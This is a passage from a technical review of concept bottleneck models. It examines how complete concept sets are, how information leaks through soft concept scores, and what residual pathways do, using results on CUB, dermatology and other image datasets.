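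In the CUB result, all birds of a species share one set of concept values. The concept set is therefore incomplete only if some species have identical values, and any other errors come from the classifier. If the species were equally common in the test set, 84.9% accuracy would require at least 170 different sets of values among the 200 species. The classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might do better.

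Without true concept values, researchers sometimes infer that a concept set is incomplete from a gap in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models with automatically generated concept lists still tend to be less accurate than black-box networks, and concludes that the lists lack information that is in the image. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a poorly trained concept predictor would produce the same gap.

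### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

The 100% for the full CUB list depends on the species-wide concept values. With the values that annotators recorded for each photograph, the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained reached 37.5%. Measured against the black-box network's 68.6% in the table, the same 112 concepts have a completeness of about 1.46 with the species-wide values and 0.54 with the per-photograph values.

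The two sets of values disagree partly because the majority vote erases variation within a species. They can also disagree when a bird's legs are hidden in the picture, because the species-wide label still records their colour. Some annotators also described a bird's tail when only its head was in the picture. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a feature that the species-wide label records as absent.

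Saralajew and colleagues call 37% the centre of a reference band rather than an upper bound, partly because a single crowdworker annotated each photograph. Yes-or-no annotations also discard visible detail. For example, two species may both have long bills, but an image model could legitimately use the length of each bill. More data might also raise the figure, since the standard CUB split has only about 24 training photographs per species.

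A weak classifier is a less likely explanation. Logistic regression, a two-layer neural network and gradient-boosted decision trees all stayed below 40% accuracy, and the more flexible methods were only slightly better than the linear one. Discarding annotations that crowdworkers were unsure about did not help either, and keeping only the most certain ones lowered accuracy because it removed information along with the noise.

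Concept bottleneck models often exceed 70% accuracy on CUB, so their accuracy must partly come from something other than the recorded concepts. To find the source, Saralajew and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the species from a finished model's concept scores. An ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on species-wide values was 72.6% accurate, and its probe was 69.0% accurate. The concept scores therefore contained nearly all the information about the species, although the annotations of individual photographs support only about half as much.

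They then limited how much of the photograph the model could use for each score. With a standard network that processes the whole bird, a probe on the concept scores identified the species 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 43% when each score had to come from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and to 32% and 16% with patches of 17 and 9 pixels. The concept predictions also got worse, from 95.8% to 90.4% correct with the largest patches, so not all of the drop reflects information that the concepts shouldn't have carried. But 43% is close to the reference band, which suggests that much of the extra accuracy comes from the rest of the bird or its surroundings.

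Even with small patches, models trained on species-wide values often computed the scores for wing, body and tail concepts from a patch on the head, which is very distinctive of the species. Someone who checks the wing and corrects its score is then changing a number that the model computed from the head. Training on the annotations of individual photographs reduced this problem but did not remove it.

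### Clinical concepts across dermatology datasets

Medical data rarely have a single concept profile per diagnosis, so they show more realistically what expert concepts can capture. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined four public datasets into 20,411 records with the same 48 concepts, such as plaque, scale, nodule and brown pigmentation. Clinicians had labeled the concepts directly in two of the datasets. For the other two, a language model extracted them from experts' written descriptions. The task was to sort each case into one of nine broad groups, such as inflammatory disease or melanoma.

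Because 74% of the cases are inflammatory, plain accuracy would not be very informative. Wermelinger and colleagues instead average two measures over the nine groups, so that rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. AUC is the probability that a case with a given diagnosis gets a higher score for that diagnosis than a case without it, and guessing gives 0.5. Average precision reflects how many of the cases that a model ranks highly for a diagnosis have it. The paper gives 0.11 as the chance level for average precision.

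| Input | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 48 concepts | 0.856 | 0.324 |
| Features from an image network | 0.891 | 0.376 |
| 48 concepts, fitted to the test cases themselves | 0.940 | 0.557 |

With chance subtracted, the concepts reach 91% of the image features' AUC and 80% of their average precision. They seem to contain most of the information this image network can use for a coarse diagnosis, though finer diagnoses would probably need more.

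For the last row, Wermelinger and colleagues tried to find the ceiling by deliberately fitting a model to the same cases they scored it on, so that only cases with identical concepts but different diagnoses would limit its score. They report that the normally trained model reaches 90.9% of this ceiling on AUC and 58.1% on average precision. When chance-level performance is subtracted from both the model's score and the ceiling, these percentages fall to 81% and 48%. The ceiling is too high for new patients, for the same reason as the counted ceiling on Derm7pt.

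No single type of concept was enough to match the full list, which had a median AUC of 0.83 in repeated resampling, against 0.71 for shapes alone, 0.69 for colours and 0.66 for textures. Yet removing any one of the 48 concepts changed the results only slightly. Wermelinger and colleagues could remove eight before average precision fell significantly, and 18 before AUC did. This is the opposite of the XOR case, because the concepts overlap so much that others can make up for a missing one. The 18 removed concepts aren't necessarily useless, since removing a different set might have affected AUC just as little.

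Weaknesses in the records could push the results in either direction. The language model may record a concept as absent because the description doesn't mention it, which removes information. Many descriptions name the disease, and an expert who already knows the diagnosis may mention mainly the features that fit it. That would make the concepts look more informative than they would be to a doctor who hasn't yet made a diagnosis.

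### How a good score can mislead

Soft concept scores can make almost any list look complete. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used random strings of letters as the concepts in models for ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The models were more than 85% accurate, and a list of terms from Roman law worked as well.

This happens because many recent models compute label scores from image features in two linear steps. They multiply the features z by a matrix W_c to get concept scores, then multiply those by a matrix W_f to get label scores. The result, W_f W_c z, equals W z for a single matrix W. With enough concepts, the model can therefore match any linear classifier on the image features, whatever the concepts are named. A completeness score computed from these soft concept scores would be close to 1 even if the concepts were nonsense.

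Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step between the image features and the concept scores. With this step, the choice of concepts does affect accuracy. They also propose checking, before training, whether each image responds strongly to a few concepts or weakly to many. This check can detect irrelevant concept lists, but it doesn't measure completeness. For example, images of two dog breeds could respond strongly to the same few concepts, which would then look relevant without distinguishing the breeds.

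Leakage may also explain part of the high scores on *CEBaB*. Abraham and colleagues describe training each concept direction to separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or unfavourably, from reviews that don't. Whether a review mentions the food is a weak predictor of its star rating, so a review's scores along those directions probably also reflect how pleased the reviewer was.

Converting the scores to hard yes-or-no predictions before measuring removes some of this extra information. Saralajew and colleagues did this with a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. When the model was trained on annotations of individual photographs, accuracy fell from 52.2% with soft scores to 38.8% with hard predictions, close to the reference band. For an ordinary concept bottleneck model, accuracy fell only from 57.2% to 52.1%. Hard predictions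 can still leak the species, because a model may make the same mistakes on every bird of that species. Estimating what correction can achieve therefore requires the true concept values.

If the map g is too weak, the measured completeness will be too low. With two features and an XOR label, a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, so a complete concept list would appear to have a completeness of only 0.5. Trying several kinds of classifier can help detect this. In the dermatology study, logistic regression had a median AUC of 0.80 and boosted trees had 0.83. As another check, Saralajew and colleagues applied the same probe to the concept embedding model's full internal representation. It reached 68.6%, slightly above the model's own 67.5%, so the probe was strong enough to find the information when it was there.

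Averages can also hide a group of cases that the concepts describe badly. In the robot experiment, the missing foot concept lowered accuracy only for robots with unfamiliar feet. Yeh and colleagues define a separate completeness score for each label, which can reveal some of these gaps. In the lesion example, with chance at 50%, the score is 0.80 overall, but 0.85 for benign lesions and 0.72 for melanomas. A score per label still misses groups within a label. Of the four profiles, the model is most accurate, at 95%, on the 400 lesions with neither irregular streaks nor irregular dots, yet it misses all 20 melanomas among them.

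## Analysing what the concepts leave out

A completeness score of 0.71 for the two lesion concepts shows that something is missing, but not which lesions are affected or why. Residual analysis provides more detail by fitting the label in two stages. A researcher first trains a predictor on the concepts alone, freezes it, and then trains a second predictor on the model's other features to reduce the remaining errors. The second predictor's contribution is the residual. The researcher can then measure how much accuracy the residual adds, list the cases where it determines the prediction, and check whether it merely repeats information in the concepts.

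### Concepts first, remainder second

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, set the pattern for adding concepts to an already trained network. They start from the network's activations for an image, called its embedding, f(x). For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their embeddings. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. The example images can come from another dataset. For HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, they took eight concepts from Derm7pt.

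With the concept scores f_C(x) in place, they fit two predictors one after the other:

1. Choose g to minimise E[L(g(f_C(x)), y)] plus a penalty on the weights of g.
2. Keep g fixed and choose r to minimise E[L(g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x)), y)].

L measures how wrong the predicted label is, and the penalty makes g rely on few concepts. Both g and r are linear, and the model adds their outputs before converting the sum into a probability. In the earlier melanoma formula, a lesion with neither irregular streaks nor irregular dots has a sum of −2 and a probability of 0.12. If the residual adds 3 because the lesion has many colours, the sum becomes 1, the probability rises to 0.73, and the model predicts melanoma. Removing r restores the concept-only model exactly, because the second step did not change g.

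The table compares both versions with the original network. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ISIC is a second set of skin lesion images.

| Dataset (measure) | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
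| HAM10000 (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The residual adds 16 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and only about two on CUB. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that their 170 general visual concepts are too coarse to separate CIFAR-100's 100 classes. When they switched to 527 concepts described in words, the concept-only model's accuracy rose to 60.0% and the residual's contribution fell to about nine points. That fits their explanation, but a longer list also gives the label predictor more directions in the embedding to use. The models built on random strings of letters showed that extra directions can raise accuracy whatever their names are.

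They also checked which predictions the residual changed on the two CIFAR datasets. The concept-only model had been unsure about most of these predictions, and they report that all of them had been wrong.

### Why a large residual does not prove that a concept is missing

In the invented lesion example, a perfect residual would raise the uncorrected model's accuracy from 74% to 90%, but only 8 of those 16 points would come from unnamed factors. The other 8 would come from compensating for the concept predictor's errors on streaks and dots, which a dermatologist could have corrected.

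Isolating the effect of what the concepts leave out requires true concept values for both stages. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* allows roughly this comparison for the 22-concept version of CUB. A linear classifier reaches 84.9% accuracy from the true concepts alone, and the model with a residual pathway exceeds 90% once every concept has its true value. The residual therefore adds at least five points that misread concepts cannot explain. Most of the datasets in the post-hoc study have no concept labels, so its performance gaps combine the effects of missing and misread concepts.

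A label predictor that is too simple also increases the residual's contribution. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows this with the XOR label. A linear predictor cannot compute XOR from two concepts, but a residual can carry the combinations "first without second" and "second without first", and adding them gives the label. Removing the residual would greatly reduce the model's accuracy even though the concept list is complete.

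The effect also appears on real images. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the post-hoc method on CUB with a larger network and got 76% accuracy from the concepts alone and 85% with the residual. When they replaced the linear label predictor with one that learns logical rules, the concept-only accuracy rose to 80% and the accuracy with a residual stayed at 85%, so nearly half of the apparent gap had come from the label predictor. On ISIC, the same replacement left the gap about the same.

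The penalty on g can contribute too. The residual predictor receives the whole embedding, including the directions that represent concepts, so it can restore weight that the penalty removed from a named concept. The residual then duplicates information that the list already covers.

### Residuals that repeat named concepts

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, call this repetition concept-residual overlap. They find significant overlap in ordinary residual models across five datasets, and report that reducing it restores the models' response to concept interventions without lowering accuracy.

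The figures below come from an earlier study by Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023). It tested each model by replacing parts of the label predictor's input, first with the true concept values, then with the concept values of another image chosen at random, and finally with the residual of another image. If the residual merely duplicates the concepts, false concept values will have little effect on the predicted label.

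CIFAR-100 is a useful test because its 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five. The group was the only concept, so supplying the correct group still leaves five equally common classes, and the correction ceiling is exactly 20%. The CUB models had the full concept list, with the same values for every image of a species.

| Dataset and model | No change | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Another image's residual |
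|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary residual | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, low-overlap residual | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| CUB, no residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| CUB, ordinary residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| CUB, low-overlap residual | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

The ordinary CUB model relied almost entirely on its residual, even though its concept list was complete. Its accuracy still rose from 79% to 93% when it received the true concepts, so a researcher who tested only corrections would have missed the problem. The two CIFAR-100 models with residuals look identical until someone changes their concepts. Only the low-overlap model uses the group to narrow the choice, as one would want. With another image's residual, it is as accurate as the model without a residual.

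Overlap between the residual and the concepts can make correction much less effective. On the knee X-rays, supplying the true values of all ten concepts raised accuracy from 69% to 96% in the model without a residual, but only from 72% to 78% in the model with an ordinary one. With a low-overlap residual, accuracy rose from 67% to 94%.

To reduce overlap, Zabounidis and colleagues added a training penalty on the mutual information I(C; R) between the concepts and the residual. Mutual information is zero only when they are statistically independent, whereas correlation can be zero even when they have a curved relationship. However, neither measure reliably predicted accuracy after correction in every setting. With residuals of 8 to 32 units on CIFAR-100, mutual information accounted for 79% to 88% of the variation in that accuracy, and correlation for at most 13%. On CUB, correlation was the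 better predictor at five of the seven residual sizes.

Making the residual independent of the named concepts need not lose unnamed information that correlates with them. Suppose lesions with irregular streaks usually have more colours. The residual can then record whether a lesion has more colours than is typical for its streaks, and a flexible label predictor can combine this with the streaks to recover the rest of the colour information. But the residual is harder to recognise because it no longer represents the number of colours itself. Accuracy can also fall in practice. On CUB with the noisy annotations of individual photographs, the low-overlap model got 73% right and the ordinary residual model 76%.

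### Counting the cases that the residual decides

A residual can be independent of the concepts and still decide most predictions, as it has to on CIFAR-100, where the concept never singles out one class. Debot and Marra therefore measure reliance separately. They run the model once as usual and once in what they call bottleneck mode, with the residual set to a value that does not depend on the image, such as its average over the training set. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the predicted label stays the same:

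SIS = P(label in normal mode = label in bottleneck mode).

A score of 1 means that the residual never changes an answer. The residual changes the answer on the images where the two modes disagree, so the same calculation also gives researchers a list of cases to inspect.

The score is estimated from a sample of n test images. Debot and Marra cite an inequality under which the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For an example score of 60% on 1,000 images, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the formula gives about 56% to 64%.

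Some agreement also arises by chance, so the score needs a baseline, as completeness does. Suppose the label predictor uses only the residual and labels 62% of lesions benign. With the residual fixed at its average, it predicts the same label for every lesion. If that label is "benign", the score is 0.62 even though the concepts have no influence.

A model can rely heavily on the residual because of how it was trained, even when its concepts are complete. Debot and Marra tested models on pairs of handwritten digits, with the two digits as concepts and their sum as the label, so the concepts fully determine the label. Models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the residual. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two modes made models with flexible label predictors accurate without the residual. Models with linear label predictors could be accurate or independent of the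 residual, but not both.

The same penalty reduced accuracy very little on CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs whose concepts do not fully determine the labels. The best linear model trained without the penalty was 84.94% accurate, and many of its largest weights for the label "young" were on residual units. With the penalty, the best model was 84.75% accurate and put most of its weight on concepts such as gray hair. The accuracy a model loses when it has to do without the residual is therefore a better guide to missing concepts than its reliance on the residual, provided that the label predictor is flexible enough.

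### Which part of the missing signal correction can reach

An unnamed factor can also influence predictions through the named concepts that accompany it, even when the model has no residual. In the formula Parisini and colleagues derived for the correction ceiling, this influence is part of S, the signal from the known concepts. U is the unnamed signal that those concepts miss, and N is label noise.

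The split is easiest to see with one known concept k and one unnamed factor u. The label is positive when a·k + b·u plus noise exceeds zero. Let k have variance 1, and let u = ρk + e, where ρ sets how strongly the factor follows the concept and e is an independent part with variance v. Substituting for u turns the sum into (a + ρb)·k + b·e plus noise, so

S = a² + 2ρab + ρ²b² and U = b²v.

The term a² is the known concept's own signal. If its score is wrong, correcting it restores this signal in full.

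The terms 2ρab and ρ²b² arise because the known concept is correlated with the unnamed factor. Correcting the concept therefore also restores part of that factor's contribution, but only the part that the concept predicts. For example, a label predictor may give irregular streaks extra weight because streaked lesions usually have more colours. A streaked lesion with a single colour then gets too high a melanoma score, even when every concept value is correct. The extra weight also becomes misleading at a clinic where streaks and colours are not correlated.

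No correction can restore b²v, which comes from the part of the factor that does not follow the known concept.

The table sets a, b and v to 1 and N to 0, so naming the factor would always raise the ceiling to 100%.

| ρ | a² | 2ρab | ρ²b² | U | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 81% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 1 | 65% |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

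In the last row, the known concept affects the label as much as in the first, but the unnamed factor cancels its effect on average, so correcting the concept gains nothing. The accuracy that a residual could add ranges from 19 to 50 points, although the unnamed factor has the same weight in every row. The size of a residual therefore does not measure the missing factor's importance.

Parisini and colleagues focused mainly on missing concepts that contradict the relationships among known ones, a situation they call concept frustration. In a task of telling gulls from terns, white upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together. A solid wing pattern is positively associated with white upperparts but negatively associated with a gull-like shape, so the three relationships conflict.

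To detect such contradictions without knowing the third concept, they compare the known concepts with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first network's embeddings down into many separate features without using labels. They give more weight to directions in the embedding that affect a black-box model's answer near its decision boundary. A pair of known concepts is frustrated if some extracted feature's relationship to the two contradicts their relationship to each other.

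In 600 simulated datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of concept bottleneck models, while a black-box model did equally well whether the hidden concepts opposed or reinforced the known relationships. The evidence from real data is weaker. Adding the omitted concept reduced the measured frustration in both the bird task and one on sarcastic headlines (p = 0.0488 for each), but those tests compared ten cross-validation runs with overlapping training data, and Parisini and colleagues knew in advance which concept was missing.

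### Routing cases to concepts or to the residual

In the post-hoc model, every image passes through both the concepts and the residual. Ghosh and colleagues instead divide the images between the two, in a procedure they call "route, interpret, repeat". It starts with a trained black-box network. A selector sends some images to an interpretable predictor, called an expert, that applies logical rules to concepts. A residual network learns the difference between the black box and this expert and handles the remaining images. The residual network then replaces the black box, and each repetition adds another expert. The procedure stops once the experts cover at least 90% of images or the accuracy of the last residual drops below 70%.

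On CUB, with a vision transformer as the black box, the residual contributed more correct answers than the first expert did. After six experts, the concepts covered 95% of the test images with 91% accuracy, compared with 92% for the black box. The concepts could therefore explain much of the first residual once there were enough different rules. On HAM10000, the experts covered 90% of the lesions.

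The cases left at the end are the hardest, and the original black box also gets many of them wrong. Their labels may be wrong or their images may not show enough, so they are a poor place to look for missing concepts. Cases that the black box gets right and a well-fitted concept predictor gets wrong are more promising, because their images demonstrably contain useful information.

The selector also receives only concept scores, so two images with the same scores always take the same route. It can find combinations of concepts that cause problems, but it cannot distinguish a melanoma from a harmless mole with the same scores.

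### From a residual to a name

These methods can estimate how much the concepts leave out and identify the cases where it matters, but they represent the missing factor only as a set of unlabelled numbers. A single residual unit may not correspond to a single factor. If a linear layer follows the residual, one can mix the residual units into new combinations and adjust the layer's weights so that every prediction stays the same.

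*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* adds directions for the missing information, then tries to match them to concepts that people can read. The model in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* estimates how strongly each residual unit varies with each named concept. These patterns might hint at what a unit encodes, but they differ from image to image, and working out what they mean is left to future research.

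Some factors that a residual finds do not belong in the concept set. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where most waterbirds appeared against water. It recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. A residual fitted to such images would gain accuracy from the background, and only a person who looked at them could decide that the background is not a property of the bird.

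A dermatologist who suspects that the missing factor is the number of colours can test this by labelling the number of colours in each training image, adding it as a concept and repeating both fits. If the residual no longer changes the diagnoses it used to determine, the new concept captures either the missing factor or something closely correlated with it.

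## The case for admitting only named concepts and naming more of them

Once the number of colours is on the list of concepts, a dermatologist can correct it like any other. One response to incomplete concept sets is to let the label predictor use only named concepts, so any further information must be named before the model can use it.

The argument for the rule is that a correction should change only what the person meant to change. Suppose a model has no concept for colours, but it scores irregular streaks at 0.9 on streaked lesions with many colours and 0.7 on those with one colour. A dermatologist who sets the score to 1 means only that the streaks are present. The new value also overwrites the information about colours, so the diagnosis may change for a reason the dermatologist cannot see. If the score held only information about streaks, setting it would not have this side effect.

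The rule creates a correction ceiling, which its supporters accept because a developer with a labelled test set can estimate it before anyone uses the model. The developer can also warn doctors that the model ignores colours, so that they check the colours themselves. When a streak score also encodes colours, accuracy is higher but nobody can tell which diagnoses depend on the colours. In the example with 1,000 lesions, supporters would choose the model that is right 82% of the time over one that reaches 90% by using unnamed information, while defenders of leakage would not. Supporters would treat the 8-point gap as a reason to look for another concept.

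### Scores that contain more than their names suggest

Researchers first blamed leakage on joint training, which rewards the concept predictor for passing on anything that helps with the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also happens without joint training. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones through two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so the correction ceiling is 50%, but the model was 69% accurate.

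Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept predictor before the label predictor, so it never received the odd-or-even labels. The leak came from its soft scores, which depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Digits that look more like a four get different scores from digits that look less like one, so the scores preserve part of the layout of the data, which the label predictor learned to use.

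In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left out a relevant concept. Each example had three independent random numbers, the concepts were whether each number was positive, and the label was whether at least two were. With only two of the concepts, the label is certain when they agree and equally likely to be either value when they differ, so the highest possible accuracy is 75%. (The paper gives a maximum of about 83%, but counting the cases gives 75%.) A network trained on the two true concepts reached exactly 75%. A jointly trained concept bottleneck model with the same two concepts exceeded 90% as long as the weight on concept errors was low. Each of its two concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts were independent.

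Giving the model a spare, unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not stop the named scores from predicting it, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The spare unit itself had an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 over repeated runs, and Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that it did not align consistently with the missing concept. But an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the prediction can be reversed, and a spread that wide means that many runs ended up near 0 or 1. The unit probably encoded the missing concept in many runs, sometimes with the sign flipped, while the named scores also leaked it.

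Hard concepts remove the graded scores, but a long list of them can still carry much unintended information. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of digit images with random planes and used the side on which an image fell as a yes-or-no concept. With 100 of these meaningless concepts, the true hard values predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, and the soft scores did so with 92%. A high accuracy ceiling therefore doesn't prove that a list is good. The rule works only if a person can recognise each concept and judge its value.

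### Why hard concepts lose accuracy

The obvious objection to hard concepts is that they make models less accurate, even if they block most leakage. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez traced this loss of accuracy to two causes.

One problem is an insufficient concept set. For example, the concepts "fur" and "tail" are true of both cats and dogs, so they can't distinguish the two. A jointly trained soft model can still learn to score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs. This barely affects concept accuracy, and the label predictor can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores. Once both scores are converted to "yes", the predictor can no longer do so.

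The other cause is predicting each concept independently. The hard models that Havasi and colleagues used draw yes-or-no concept values at random, with the scores as probabilities, then average the resulting label predictions. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that is equally likely to have fur or scales. If the model scores each at 0.5 and draws them independently, half the draws give the animal both or neither. A soft model can avoid this problem because its label predictor can learn that the two scores describe alternatives.

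To fix this, they predicted the concepts one at a time, each from the image and the concept values already drawn. The table shows results on CUB with all 112 concepts. This concept set is complete, so only the second cause can apply.

| Model | Birds with every concept right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, independent concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
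| Hard, concepts in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft model with λ = 0.01 identified 82% of the birds but got the full set of concepts right for one bird in a thousand. The sequential hard model's accuracy was within a percentage point of the best soft model's, so on this task a hard model could avoid leakage with little loss of accuracy. The comparison favors the hard models in two ways. They had a more flexible label predictor, and since every species in CUB has its own concept profile, predicting the concepts in sequence may amount to choosing a species and filling in its remaining concepts. Correcting concepts made the hard models more accurate on both CUB and a set of hospital records, but made the jointly trained soft models less accurate.

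Predicting concepts in sequence cannot supply a missing concept. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a residual pathway made of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, and suggested that people inspect these and add any they recognise to the list. They also proposed another completeness score to judge whether a list needs this pathway. The score, I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. It equals 1 exactly when the image adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. On CUB, the score reached 1 before the accuracy of predicting labels from true concepts stopped rising. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to concepts that a photograph can hide, such as the colour of a bird's belly.

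### Measuring leakage

Developers need to be able to detect leakage to keep it out. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini et al., 2025) defines two measures of it. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the label, beyond what the concept's true value carries. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that predicted concepts carry about one another.

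In the lesion example, knowing whether a lesion has irregular streaks removes 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis. If the predicted streak score removes 0.40 bits, the extra 0.11 bits must come from something other than the streaks.

A low leakage value is weaker evidence than a high one because the measure is a difference, so losses can cancel gains. For example, a score that often misses faint streaks loses information about the diagnosis, but it may gain as much by encoding colours, which would make the measured leakage zero.

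The measure also covers only what passes through the concept scores. Skirzyński and colleagues computed it for four kinds of model on their robot task, in a single run. It was 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.10 for a concept embedding model, but only 0.002 for an energy-based model, which scores how well images, concepts and labels fit together. The energy-based model had the best score of the four, but it predicts the label from the image without using the concepts until someone intervenes, so extra information in its concept scores would do little to improve those predictions.

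### Training each score to hold one concept

The usual training loss rewards a score for predicting its concept, but nothing in it penalises the score for containing anything else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the missing penalty. In simplified notation, their model maximises

log q(y | z) + β Σ_j log q(c_j | z_j) − γ Σ_j KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) ).

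Here z_j is the score for concept j, and z is the set of all the scores. The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards scores from which one can recover the true concept values c_j. The last term compares the score computed from the image x with the score one would predict from the true concept value alone. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. β and γ weight the last two terms.

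For yes-or-no concepts, Almudévar and colleagues set target scores of 3 for a present concept and −3 for an absent one, and add random noise with variance 1 to every score. The KL penalty is then half the squared distance between the score before noise and its target. Training therefore pulls the streak score of every streaked lesion towards 3, however many colours the lesion has, and the noise obscures the small differences that remain. A person corrects a concept by entering 3 or −3, the values on which training has centred the scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a related penalty on all the information that the concept layer holds about the image, whereas Almudévar and colleagues' penalty does not penalise information about the concept itself.

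To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors off the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those factors the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. In MPI3D and Shapes3D, which contain images of simple objects with known shapes, colours and positions, the task is to name the shape.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, strong penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary model | Label accuracy, strong penalty |
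|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On Shapes3D, the ordinary model classified every shape correctly, even though its concepts are poor predictors of shape. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell to 30.1%, almost the same as the 29.7% of a sequential hard model. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a drop should not count against the method, because it predicts the concepts about as accurately as before. They are right on this dataset, since the lost accuracy had never come from the named concepts.

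The penalty was much less effective on varied photographs, removing about a twentieth of the measured leakage on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on such data. On Shapes3D, a weaker penalty reduced measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, yet the model still named every shape correctly. The leakage figure covers only the colours of the floor and walls, so the scores probably still encoded the shape.

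Where the concepts were informative, the constrained models responded better to corrections than ordinary ones, whose errors could increase after several corrections. On AwA2, which had little leakage to begin with, all the methods did about equally well. Choosing γ is difficult because a developer cannot directly measure leakage about a factor that nobody has labelled. Almudévar and colleagues suggest instead measuring how closely the scores match the known concepts.

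### Finding concepts to add

Correction cannot raise a model that satisfies the constraint above the ceiling, so any further improvement has to come from changing the list. Leakage can help identify what to change. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend comparing soft and hard versions of a model. If the soft scores predict the label much better, the list may be irrelevant to the task or may need finer concepts, which an expert can help define.

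Concepts that people or language models list in advance may also predict the label poorly or be impossible to learn from the available data, as De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. Several recent methods therefore start from what a network has already learned and name it afterwards.

*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Shang and colleagues, describes a model that allows unnamed directions but tries to name them. It starts with a bank of phrases that CLIP can match to images, and adds unnamed directions only for classes those phrases explain poorly. When a direction gets a name, it moves from the residual to the list of concepts. But training shapes each direction to improve accuracy, not to represent one property, so a phrase may describe only part of what the direction encodes.

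Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, choose concepts by how much they help to reproduce a black-box model's output. They call that model the teacher. The candidates are the thousands of unnamed features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The method repeats four steps:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as a weighted sum of the features selected so far, and compute the residual R, the part of the outputs that this sum misses.
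2. Take the inputs with the largest residuals and find the regions that influence the teacher but not the current model.
3. Shortlist the features that are active in those regions, and score each feature j by ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖, where c_j lists its activations over the whole dataset. A high score means that the feature varies in step with the errors.
4. Add the feature with the highest score and retrain the label predictor.

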